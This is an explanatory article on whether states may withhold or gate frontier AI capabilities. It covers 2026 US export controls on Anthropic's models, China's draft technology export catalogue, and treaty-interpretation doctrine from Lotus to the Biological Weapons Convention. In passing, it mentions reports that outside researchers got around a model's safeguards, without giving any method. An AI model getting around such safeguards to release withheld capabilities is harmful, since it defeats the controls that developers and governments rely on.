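# International agreements on withholding or gating frontier AI capabilities

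## What it means to withhold or gate an AI capability

A frontier AI capability is something that only the most advanced AI models can do at a given time, such as carrying out a long attack on a computer network without human help. A developer or a state that controls such a model can withhold the capability by giving no outsider access to it, or gate it by giving access only to those who meet a condition, such as passing an identity check, having a certain nationality, declaring a purpose or holding a licence. Outsiders are people outside the company when a developer decides, and usually people outside the country or without its nationality when a state does. In 2026 the United States and then China began to make such decisions about their own companies' models, and no treaty sets a general rule on whether states may do this.

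### The American controls of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which concerns AI models with advanced cyber capabilities. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of those capabilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers participate voluntarily. They may ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and choose those partners together with officials. Nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing for developing or releasing new models. The order also leaves agencies' powers under other laws unchanged, and the Commerce Department used some of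 those powers ten days after the signing.

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public. A legal analysis on Mondaq describes Fable 5 as essentially Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, with safeguards built in. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which describes a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at such short notice. It switched both models off for every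 customer, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day.

Lutnick's reasons for acting are still disputed. In his letter, he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He seems not to have set out the evidence for this, since four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to him on 18 June asking for the factual basis and the technical evaluations (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether other models, including ones that anyone can download, had the same capability. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists three rival explanations in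 *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*: that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, that the administration was escalating an older quarrel with Anthropic over military use of its models, and that outside researchers had found a way around the new model's safeguards.

Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, that it no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the entities listed in "Annex A" and to their foreign employees. According to the letter, reproduced in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards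 and releases. Lutnick kept the right to change the scope of the licence requirements, and the other requirements stayed in force, as Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports. Fable 5, the version meant for the public, therefore remained unavailable. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began to restore access worldwide. In the interim the company had changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq, presumably so that it could sort users if necessary.

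The letter of 12 June formally gated the two models by nationality and licence, but in practice it withheld them from everybody, including Americans, because Anthropic could not check who met the condition. Any agreement that restricts access by nationality would have the same effect if nobody could verify users' nationality.

### Why treating access as an export was new

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. American law extends them to "deemed exports", the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The Commerce Department can also notify an individual company that it needs a licence for specified exports by sending an is-informed letter, such as the letter of 12 June.

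Lawyers at Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, give its two substantive grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that act, lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or end user in countries such as China and Russia.

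Lutnick used two existing provisions in a new way. Earlier controls had covered chips and computing hardware, and a January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer. If the letter covered the models themselves and not only their weights or source code, it was the first American export control to do so, according to Mayer Brown's lawyers.

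The more consequential step concerned remote use. Customers of Fable 5 never received the weights. They sent requests to Anthropic's servers and got answers back, either in an app or through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code changes hands. Industry relied on those opinions, which were still on the department's website. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, and Mayer Brown's lawyers read the bill as a sign that the department did not yet have that power. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the change as a shift from transfers of sensitive technology to "the mere usage"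 of a model.

The letter's geographical reach was also unprecedented. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The same lawyers grant that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave the department a factual basis for fearing diversion. They also offer a narrower reading, in which the department wanted to control what these two models could produce and made no claim over AI models in general. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has sued to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that it exceeds the department's powers under the statute.

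### From secrecy to published weights

Several levels of access lie between total secrecy and a free download, and they differ in who makes the decision and whether anyone can reverse it.

| Step | Who can use the capability | Who decides | Can the decision be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | The developer, unless a government has legal power over its staff's access | Yes, the developer can widen access at any time |
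| Vetted partners | Organisations on a list | The developer, the government, or both together | Yes, by closing accounts |
| Public access with safeguards | Anyone with an account, for requests that the safeguards let through | The developer; a government can order it to stop | Yes, within hours |
| Regional limits | Users in certain countries or of certain nationalities | The developer or its home government | Yes, but the limit holds only if someone can check where users are or who they are |
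| Open weights | Anyone with a copy and enough hardware | The developer, or a government that must approve the release | No, the copies remain in circulation |

Each of the first three steps occurred in 2026. In April, Anthropic let a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government test an earlier Mythos model under its own Project Glasswing. Annex A was also a list of vetted partners, but the government made the final decision. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners on 26 June after the government asked it to start small, though no licence requirement backed that request. Looking only at the law would therefore miss some of the gates.

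Regional limits are better seen as a restriction on the other steps than as a separate step, since a developer can confine either partner access or public access to certain countries. Safeguards also make the table's categories less distinct, because a member of the public who bypasses them in the restrained model gains access to the capability the developer meant to withhold. Mayer Brown's lawyers attribute the letter of 12 June to a report of such a bypass method.

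"Reversible" also needs a qualification. A developer can stop future use by closing an account, but it cannot recall a software flaw that the user has already found with the model, or attack code already written. With the downloadable weights at the bottom of the table, the developer cannot stop future use either. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* explains that developers and businesses run downloaded weights on their own machines and adapt them. Customers of a closed service, by contrast, never hold the model. At the top of the table, the developer still uses a capability that it withholds from every outsider. Withholding therefore restricts who benefits from a capability or suffers from it, but does not by itself mean that nobody uses it.

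### China's Announcement No. 48

China's largest developers publish the weights of many of their models. Publication cannot be undone, so a Chinese government that wants to control access must first decide whether to allow it. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. They did so in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), or Announcement No. 48. The catalogue changes are a draft, but temporary registration of related technology exports has applied since the day the announcement was published.

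Only the list is a draft, and the ministries took comments on it until 15 November. If they adopt it, exporters will not be allowed to send the prohibited technologies abroad and will need a licence for the restricted ones. For anyone outside China, the first group would be withheld and the second gated. Six of the AI entries would be prohibited and seventeen would require a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

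A duty to register already applies. Before exporting any of the 40 technologies, a company must enter the parties, destination, intended use and expected price in a MOFCOM database. It must do so when it transfers ownership of the technology abroad or licenses it for use there, when a foreign entity becomes the owner or actual controller, and in any other case the ministry specifies. The duty also covers exports that are under way but not yet complete. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to ministry answers reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Registration gives the ministry information but, unlike a licence, does not require its approval. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no earlier revision of the catalogue in which the ministries had paired a draft with interim registration.

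For large models, the draft would require a licence to export the "core technology", which includes weights, key checkpoints (saved intermediate versions), source code, architecture, and methods of training and of running the model efficiently. A model comes under this entry if it meets any one of these tests:

- developers used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, to train it;
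- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers among its weights;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

The tests cover very different sets of models. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, and the highest total was roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four had passed the size threshold of 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The top-ten test is the loosest. It counts specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency and worldwide volume of use as well as general performance, and the ministries don't specify whose rankings count. A fairly weak but popular model could therefore need a licence. Computing and size are easy to measure, though a developer can deliberately keep a model below the size threshold.

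Other entries depend on a model's training data or purpose. The draft prohibits the export of models offered as services if they were trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive legal category of data, and restricts the export of those trained on "important data". It also prohibits the export of AI technology for generating malicious code that meets set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Defenders need AI technology for finding software flaws as much as attackers do, and the draft would allow its export under licence.

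The ministry's controls apply to the movement of the technology itself. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quote its spokesperson as saying that the controls don't cover use of a restricted large model through an API, an app, a web page or software as a service, or use of a light version on the user's own device. Installing the model on infrastructure abroad is controlled, but an automatic licence is available where risks are fairly easy to control, for example in the company's own overseas cloud. This is close to the reverse of Lutnick's letter, under which a customer in Toronto lost Fable 5 on 12 June although no weights had moved. Under the Chinese draft, the same customer could keep using a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but exporting a copy of its weights would require a licence.

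The draft's AI controls are lenient toward open weights. They exclude technology already in the public domain, whether through open-source release or academic papers, and the ministry promises an automatic licence for new open-source releases, granted almost immediately on filing. The exclusion makes sense because a state cannot recall files that people around the world have copied, but ChinaTalk points out that it also gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Xie and Huang report that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would receive further help with exports for joint capacity-building, so membership of an international body may affect access to Chinese technology.

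There is no sign that the ministries adopted the list in the days after comments closed. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's article, dated 17 November, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), dated 20 November, both treat it as a draft. Akin, an American law firm, describes the comment deadline as still to come, so its text may be somewhat older than its date. Both firms treat the registration duty as in force, and Akin considers its exact scope unsettled.

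### Treaties, political commitments and companies

The examples so far all fall under national law. A treaty is a written agreement under international law, between states or between states and international organisations, that the parties intend to be legally binding. It can have any title, so a "convention", a "protocol" or an exchange of letters can be a treaty. It binds only the states that have consented to it, and a state that breaks it is legally responsible to the other parties and may have to make reparation.

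A political commitment is an undertaking between governments that they do not intend to be legally binding. Governments may take it very seriously and can lose trust or cooperation if they break it, but breaking it is not in itself a breach of international law. The standard example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states set out principles for security in Europe. Its text rules out registering it with the United Nations as a treaty. People often call both treaties and political commitments "international agreements", which is one reason why reports of a new AI agreement between two governments can mislead readers about what either government is obliged to do.

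Private companies are not parties to treaties or political commitments between governments. Froman mentions Andrea Miotti's proposal for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. Such a treaty would bind the governments that concluded it, and each would then have to bind the developers on its territory through legislation, licences or orders. Anthropic's promise in June to work with Washington on protocols and releases was made by a company to its own government, so it was neither a treaty nor a political commitment of this kind.

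### Using, refusing and having to refuse

Discussions of AI agreements tend to conflate whether a state may use a capability, whether it may refuse the capability to others, and whether it must refuse it. Answering one of these questions seldom settles the others.

A treaty that forbade its parties to attack hospital networks with AI would limit how states use their models. It would not settle whether a foreign hospital can insist on access to a model that finds security flaws in its own network, or whether a state has to keep such a model away from criminals. Conversely, the Chinese draft would forbid companies to export certain technology for generating malicious code, but it contains no rule on whether China's own agencies may use that technology.

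Permission to refuse access is easily confused with a duty to refuse it, because the outsider has no access in either case. The difference matters when the holder changes its mind, since only a duty prevents it from granting access later. If a treaty had obliged the United States to keep Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, Lutnick would have broken it on 26 June, when he restored access for the foreign employees of the Annex A organisations. If a treaty had instead given foreign users a right to the model, he would have broken it a fortnight earlier, when he cut off their access.

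## What follows when an agreement is silent

No treaty obliged Lutnick to keep Mythos 5 from foreign nationals, and no treaty gave them a right to use it. An agreement is silent on a kind of conduct when it has no term that forbids, requires or permits that conduct. A government that wants to withhold an AI capability from another party to a silent agreement can defend itself with a short argument:

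1. A rule of international law binds a state only if the state has accepted it.
2. The agreement contains no rule on access to AI capabilities.
3. No rule outside the agreement requires the state to grant access.
4. Therefore the state may withhold the capability.

If "may" means only that the state breaks no rule, the conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who disputes it has to dispute a premise. The first premise goes back to a 1927 judgment about a shipping accident. The second depends on how much an agreement contains beyond its express words. Rules outside the agreement, such as those on trade or human rights, can make the third false even when the first two are true.

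### The Lotus judgment

On 2 August 1926, the French steamer Lotus collided with the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt on the high seas off Lesbos. The Turkish ship sank and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer on watch during the collision, and a criminal court sentenced him to 80 days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds.

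France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. They had agreed in a 1923 convention to decide questions of jurisdiction by "the principles of international law", which the convention did not list. France argued that Turkey needed a rule authorising the prosecution. Turkey answered that it needed no such rule as long as none forbade it. The judges divided evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The Court reasoned that states make the law that binds them, through treaties and generally accepted usages, and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed."

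The Lotus principle is the idea that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. In *常設国際司法裁判所Lotus号事件判決の再検討（1）*, a Japanese re-examination of the Lotus case, 和仁 (2026) explains that lawyers also call it a residual rule because each state's own sovereignty applies where international law contains neither a prohibition nor a permission.

The first premise needs correcting, as the reference to usages shows. A customary rule, which grows out of general practice that states accept as law, can bind a state that never expressly agreed to it. More accurately, a restriction on a state needs a basis in treaty or custom and cannot be presumed.

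Several passages in the judgment support a narrower reading than the slogan suggests. In the agreement that brought the case to court, the two governments asked whether Turkey had acted contrary to international law and, if so, against which principles, so the judges looked for prohibitions. The judges added that the nature of international law called for the same approach, so the wording of the question weakens the principle but doesn't dispose of it. They also considered whether criminal jurisdiction might follow the opposite default, with prosecutions of this kind forbidden unless a rule allowed them. Even then, they said, they would first have to establish that such a restriction existed. Since the result was the same either way, a later court could treat the broad statement about independence as unnecessary to the decision.

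The judgment also contains an opposite default rule, that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a rule permits it. Most withholding of AI capabilities needs no such permission. A government that orders a developer at home to close foreign accounts acts on its own territory, but it would need permission to send officials to switch off a copy of the model in a foreign data centre. Judge Bernard Loder, who dissented, went further and argued that the independence of states itself imposes some limits, even if no custom establishes them. In his view, one such limit barred a state from applying its criminal law to what foreigners do in foreign territory.

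In 1958, states agreed to limit the freedom that Turkey had won in 1927, which is how the Court had expected such freedoms to end. Under their convention on the high seas, only the state whose flag the ship flies or the state of the accused person's nationality may prosecute after a collision.

### Nuclear weapons and the missing answer

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. Some states objected that the word "permitted" implied a state needed authorisation, and they quoted the Lotus judgment against that idea. Other states doubted whether the judgment's remarks were still good law and applied to a case about nuclear war.

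In the International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion on the Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges avoided that argument. The nuclear-weapon states before them either accepted or did not dispute that humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war, restricted them, so the burden of proof mattered little. The judges still took a position close to the one in *Lotus*. They found no rule that makes a weapon's legality depend on specific authorisation, and observed that states outlaw weapons by prohibiting them.

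The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a summary of the opinion, gives the votes on its substance:

| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| No treaty or custom specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| No treaty or custom prohibits it comprehensively and universally | 11 to 3 |
| A threat or use of force that breaks the UN Charter's rules is unlawful | Unanimous |
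| Any threat or use must also be compatible with humanitarian law and with specific treaty obligations | Unanimous |
| Threat or use would generally be unlawful, but the Court cannot decide about extreme self-defence, with a state's survival at stake | 7 to 7, decided by the president's casting vote |
| States must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the negotiations to a conclusion | Unanimous |

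Many lawyers see the 7–7 paragraph as a *non liquet*, a court's finding that the law gives no clear answer. Of the seven judges who voted against the paragraph, three had also rejected the finding that no comprehensive prohibition existed, and the other four had accepted it.

If the Lotus principle settled every doubtful case, the judges should have had an answer for extreme self-defence: nobody had proved a prohibition, so a state would be free to act. They did not reason that way. A defender of Lotus can reply that the Court had plenty of rules, such as the duty never to make civilians the object of attack, and was unsure only how those rules applied. A default rule decides cases that no other rule covers. It can't decide how an existing rule applies to facts that the judges don't have. I find no way of reading the votes that settles this

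 disagreement, and an advisory opinion binds no state in any case. For AI the practical lesson is modest. A government that relies on silence to withhold a capability in an emergency, say a model that could stop an attack on another country's hospitals, can't be sure that a court would fall back on freedom of action.

### Kosovo, and why "not prohibited" may be less than "permitted"

Kosovo declared independence from Serbia on 17 February 2008, and the General Assembly asked the same court whether the declaration was "in accordance with international law". The judges took this to mean only whether international law prohibited it. On 22 July 2010 they found, by ten votes to four, that the declaration had not violated international law. They tested it against general international law, a Security Council resolution and the framework for Kosovo's provisional self-government, as Muharremi explains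 in *A Note on the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Kosovo*. This is Lotus reasoning, although the 44-page main opinion does not cite the case, according to *Not liking Lotus in Kosovo* (2010).

In *Declaration of Judge Simma*, a short statement attached to the opinion, Simma (2010) supported the majority's answer but objected to its method. He argued that the majority had inferred legality directly from the lack of a prohibition, and so had treated everything that is not forbidden as equally lawful. He distinguished degrees of non-prohibition, from "tolerated" through "permissible" to "desirable". An act that the law merely tolerates is "not illegal", but not necessarily "legal". The law may also be deliberately neutral on a subject. Simma distinguished this from a *non liquet*, in which judges can't determine what the law is, because when the law is neutral it is clear that it doesn't regulate the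 matter.

His distinction matters when a state claims that others must respect its choice, but not when the state wants only to avoid a finding of breach. The Kosovo judges never called the declaration acceptable, as the commentary *Kosovo Advisory Opinion* stresses, and they did not decide Kosovo's final status. Similarly, a ruling that no law forbids Washington to withhold Mythos 5 would leave open whether Washington has a right to do so.

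### How to read an agreement that lacks the word

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out how states make, interpret and end treaties, checking the second premise takes more than searching the agreement for a clause on access. The United States has never ratified the convention, but it accepts many of its provisions as customary law, and international courts apply its articles on interpretation as custom.

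Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the parties to perform a treaty in good faith, so a party can't follow the wording of its promise while defeating its purpose. But the International Court of Justice held in 1988 that good faith governs how states carry out their obligations and does not create an obligation where none would otherwise exist. An outsider who wants access therefore needs to base its claim on some duty already in the agreement.

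Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out how to interpret a treaty's terms. Suppose that a treaty obliges each party to give the others "technical assistance" in protecting hospitals, and one party asks another for access to a model that finds flaws in hospital networks. The interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, and "technical assistance" could well include the use of a model. The interpreter also considers the context, which includes the rest of the text, the preamble, the annexes, and any agreement about the treaty that all the parties made when they concluded it. An annex that listed only training courses and spare parts would point to a narrower meaning.

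The interpreter also reads the words in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Here, the purpose of protecting hospitals favours access. But a purpose doesn't justify every result that would serve it, because the parties may have wanted both to protect hospitals and to keep their best models at home, and the wording may be their compromise.

Under Article 31, the interpreter must also consider any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and any later practice that shows such an agreement. The outsider would have a good case if every party had supplied models on request for ten years and treated this as its duty, but a poor one if only one party had done so, out of generosity. The interpreter must also consider other rules of international law that apply between the parties, and give a word a special meaning if the parties intended one.

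The interpreter considers drafting history last. Under Article 32, the interpreter may use the negotiating record and the circumstances of the treaty's conclusion to confirm a reading, but may use them to determine the meaning only if the earlier steps leave it ambiguous or obscure, or lead to an absurd or unreasonable result.

### Implied duties and words that grow

A treaty can impose a duty that isn't written in any of its articles. In 1996 the International Court of Justice compared two treaties on nuclear-free zones. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, for Latin America, expressly prohibits its parties from using nuclear weapons. The Treaty of Rarotonga, for the South Pacific, prohibits its parties from manufacturing, acquiring or possessing nuclear explosive devices but doesn't expressly ban their use. A state can't use a bomb without possessing it, however, and the Court held that a ban on use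 was the "necessary consequence" of the other prohibitions.

The judges did not extend this reasoning to every treaty on nuclear weapons. They found that treaties dealing only with matters such as testing or deployment might foreshadow a general ban on use but did not amount to one. A state that has stopped testing can still fire the weapons it has. So a useful test for an implied prohibition is whether a party could do something the treaty doesn't mention and still keep every promise it made.

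General words can also come to cover things the parties never had in mind. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica free navigation on Nicaragua's San Juan River "con objetos de comercio", which Nicaragua took to mean navigation with goods to trade. The International Court of Justice (2009) translated the phrase as "for the purposes of commerce" and gave "commerce" its present meaning, so Costa Rican boats could carry tourists. Under the court's reasoning, when parties to a long-term treaty use a generic term knowing that its meaning is likely to change, a court presumes they intended the treaty to follow that change.

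Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009) criticises this approach because the modern meaning now prevails whatever the parties understood by the word in 1858. The criticism casts doubt on the first premise, since none of the negotiators imagined that they were accepting a rule about tourists. The judges' view is that a state accepted the word, including the possibility that its meaning would broaden. That seems reasonable for "commerce", and would be reasonable for "software" or "technology" in a treaty that AI has overtaken. But it can't work for a number, because a limit of 10^26 operations stays the same however much developers learn to do with fewer. A broader meaning also can't create a new kind of duty, since no modern meaning of "commerce" would oblige Nicaragua to provide Costa Rica with boats. A single government can also be divided over how far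 old terms reach, as the United States was over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in the 1980s.

In the same judgment, the Court found that Costa Ricans living on the river bank had a customary right to fish there, because they had long done so and Nicaragua had not protested. Opinio Juris objects that the catch may have been too small for Nicaragua to care about. Either way, a state that supplies AI models abroad and wants to remain free to stop would be wise to put on record that it regards the supply as voluntary.

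### Why the parties left it out

The reason negotiators left a matter out of an agreement affects how far an interpreter should go in filling the gap.

Sometimes an agreement is silent because the parties never thought of the issue. Nobody decided to exclude tourists from the 1858 treaty, so reading it to include them takes away nothing that Nicaragua had negotiated to keep. When the silence is an oversight, the treaty's purpose can be a strong guide to how to read it.

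Sometimes an agreement is silent because the negotiators considered an issue and could not agree on it, as happened with the 1923 convention at issue in the Lotus case. Turkey had proposed extending its jurisdiction to crimes committed in other countries, and the drafters dropped the proposal. France later relied on that rejection. The Permanent Court of International Justice found the treaty's wording clear enough without the history, and pointed out that the drafters had also dropped an earlier text limiting Turkish jurisdiction to crimes committed in Turkey. The drafting history therefore favored neither side, and general international law governed the question. An interpreter has good reason not to read into such a silence a term that either side sought and failed to get.

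Silence can also be deliberate. The parties may want to leave each government free to decide, or they may think that another treaty already covers the matter. Only the first motive helps a state that wants to withhold something, and it is often clear from the negotiating record that governments had different motives. In the case of the Biological Weapons Convention, delegates were still arguing about the motive 24 years later.

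### The missing verb in the Biological Weapons Convention

Under Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the parties undertake never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for peaceful purposes. The same ban covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. The word "use" does not appear in the list of prohibited acts or in the convention's title.

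The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of bacteriological weapons in war, but several states joined it with reservations that kept a right to use them in retaliation. If the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not cover use, a state with such a reservation could still claim that right, even though the convention forbade it to own the weapons.

At the fourth BWC review conference, held in Geneva in November and December 1996, some delegations called the omission of the word "use" from the convention's ban an imperfection that still needed correcting. Others held that the negotiators had written the convention to complement the Geneva Protocol and had seen no need to repeat the protocol's ban on use. One delegation suspected that the omission was linked to states' reservations to the protocol, and cited the negotiating record to support its doubt that the convention banned use at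 all.

Iran proposed adding the word "use" to the title and to Article I. Several delegations were sympathetic, but others feared that amending one article would open the rest of the convention to weakening changes. They also feared that an amendment could create two classes of party, because states that had not yet accepted it might appear to condone the use of biological weapons. South Africa instead offered wording for a declaration. The title of its working paper, which the Federation of American Scientists lists among the conference documents, already included the phrase "A violation of Article I".

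Applied to this dispute, the Vienna Convention's method gives a fairly clear result:

- **Ordinary meaning.** No verb covers use directly, but "retain" comes close. A government that decides to release an agent no longer holds it for a peaceful purpose, so it breaks Article I before the release. This is true even of a culture that it had lawfully kept for vaccine research.
- **Context and purpose.** Delegations relied on the ninth paragraph of the preamble, which expresses the intention to prevent the use of biological weapons. A reading that banned possession and allowed use would make nonsense of it.
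- **Later agreement.** The parties declared in the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996) that any use inconsistent with peaceful purposes "is effectively a violation of Article I".
- **Drafting history.** The record that one delegation cited points the other way, but it is a supplementary means, and the earlier steps leave it little to decide.

A sceptic could say that the conference changed the convention while claiming to interpret it. Article XI sets out a procedure for amendments, which the parties didn't follow. The conference wrote that it "reaffirms" the ban on use, as though the ban had always been there, but the word "effectively" sounds like a hedge. Five months earlier, the International Court of Justice had said that the convention prohibits possession and "reinforces" the prohibition of use, which suggests that the judges thought the ban on use came mainly from elsewhere.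 Another difficulty is that some parties didn't attend the conference in Geneva.

The declaration is still better seen as interpretation. In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded that a decision at a conference of parties can embody an agreement on a treaty's meaning if it expresses agreement in substance, whatever its form. The 1996 declaration also needed to add very little, because it is practically impossible to use a biological weapon without first acquiring or retaining it. *The Fourth Review Conference of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (Dando and Pearson, 2016) lists the statement on use among the conference's achievements, and a later draft declaration published by the Acronym Institute repeats that Article I effectively prohibits use.

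At the same BWC Review Conference, the delegates also settled whether the treaty covers genetic engineering, which it does not mention and which had barely begun in 1972. They reaffirmed that Article I covers agents "naturally or artificially created or altered" and applies to developments from genome research. The parties could apply the article to new science without amending the text because it defines its subject by purpose and contains no list of germs.

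### What silence gives each side

If an interpreter has gone through all these steps and found no express or implied duty to supply a capability or to refuse it, then state A, which controls the capability, has a bare liberty to withhold it from state B. A bare liberty is the freedom to do something that no duty forbids, and it places no duty on anyone else. In 1913, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished it from a claim, which is a right that another party has a duty to satisfy.

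B has no claim to access. If A refuses, B can protest, but A owes it neither the model nor compensation. A, in turn, has no claim that B go without the capability. B may train its own model, buy access from state C, hire A's engineers or fund a rival model with freely downloadable weights, and A has no legal complaint if this makes its refusal pointless. If B stole the weights, A could complain, but only under rules against theft or intrusion, because A's liberty to refuse access doesn't protect it against either.

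The court cases have the same structure. Turkey was free to prosecute Demons, but France remained free to prosecute him too. The Court found that Kosovo broke no rule by declaring independence, but this finding did not oblige any other state to recognise it.

B can also retaliate. If no rule obliges B to sell A rare minerals or chips, it can stop selling them in response to A withholding a model. A government that calls its freedom to refuse a "sovereign right" may be correct in a loose sense, but other governments are equally free to retaliate.

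When international agreements are silent, the United States is also free to restrict Anthropic's exports or leave them alone. Anthropic therefore could not rely on that silence to resist Lutnick's letter of 12 June. American law determines how far the government can restrict the company.

### A treaty that caps training

The main rule of a hypothetical treaty is that no party may train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations, or allow anyone on its territory to do so. The treaty's aim, stated in its preamble, is to prevent the loss of human control over AI. No term covers the use of models or access to them. Before the treaty came into force, a company in state A finished training a model above the limit, and this model is better than any other at finding flaws in hospital networks. A lets its own hospitals use the model. State B, also a party to the treaty, asks for access, and A refuses.

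Whether A has broken the treaty by using the model depends on what "train" means. Training a model ordinarily means adjusting the numbers that make it up, and running a finished model does not do that. "Train" is a general word, so its meaning could grow to include new methods of improving a model after its first release, and the treaty's purpose would support counting the extra operations towards the cap. But the word could hardly extend to a hospital's everyday use of the model.

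A cap on training also does not imply a ban on using models. The Treaty of Rarotonga does imply a ban on using nuclear weapons, because its parties gave up possessing them and a state can't use weapons it doesn't possess. The imagined treaty restricts only training, so A could comply indefinitely while running a model it already had. A cap on training resembles a ban on nuclear tests in this respect. The answer would differ for a model that A had trained in breach of the cap, because a state that breaks a treaty must remedy the breach as far as it can, and that might mean deleting the weights.

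B's request for access has even less support in the treaty. A can comply with the cap whether or not it supplies the model, so the cap implies neither a duty to supply it nor a duty to refuse. Two narrow exceptions are plausible. Good faith would forbid A from giving the weights to a state outside the treaty so that developers there could train the model further on A's behalf, because A would be evading its own promise. And if the treaty provided for inspections, inspectors might need enough access to check how much computing a developer had used, though a right to examine the model would not help B's hospitals.

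The preamble does little to help B either. A concern about losing control favours limiting who has powerful models. A sentence about sharing the benefits of AI would improve B's position, but a preamble mainly guides how the treaty's other provisions are read, and the only duty in them is about training. The parties probably could not create a duty to share defensive models just by declaring, a few years later, that the treaty had always required it. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention made a similar declaration about use in 1996, but the word "retain" in that treaty already covered nearly every case of use. No word in this treaty comes close to "supply", so its parties would need an amendment or a new agreement.

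If the negotiating record showed that B had proposed a clause on access and A had blocked it, that would confirm A's reading. But if A had also proposed a clause reserving its freedom to refuse and B had blocked it, the record would prove little, as in the Lotus case.

B has one argument that arises only because the treaty includes a cap. Ordinarily, a state that can't get a capability from others may build its own. By joining, B promised not to train a model as large as the one A already has, so it gave up its main alternative to A's help and received no claim to that help in return. B could argue that good faith bars A from exploiting an advantage that the treaty preserves. A would answer that B knew about the older model when it signed, and that treaty interpretation is not a way to repair a bad bargain. A has the stronger argument under the Vienna Convention's method. During the negotiations,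 B could have asked for a clause on access or for a cap that also covered models already trained.

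## What existing international agreements say about access to AI

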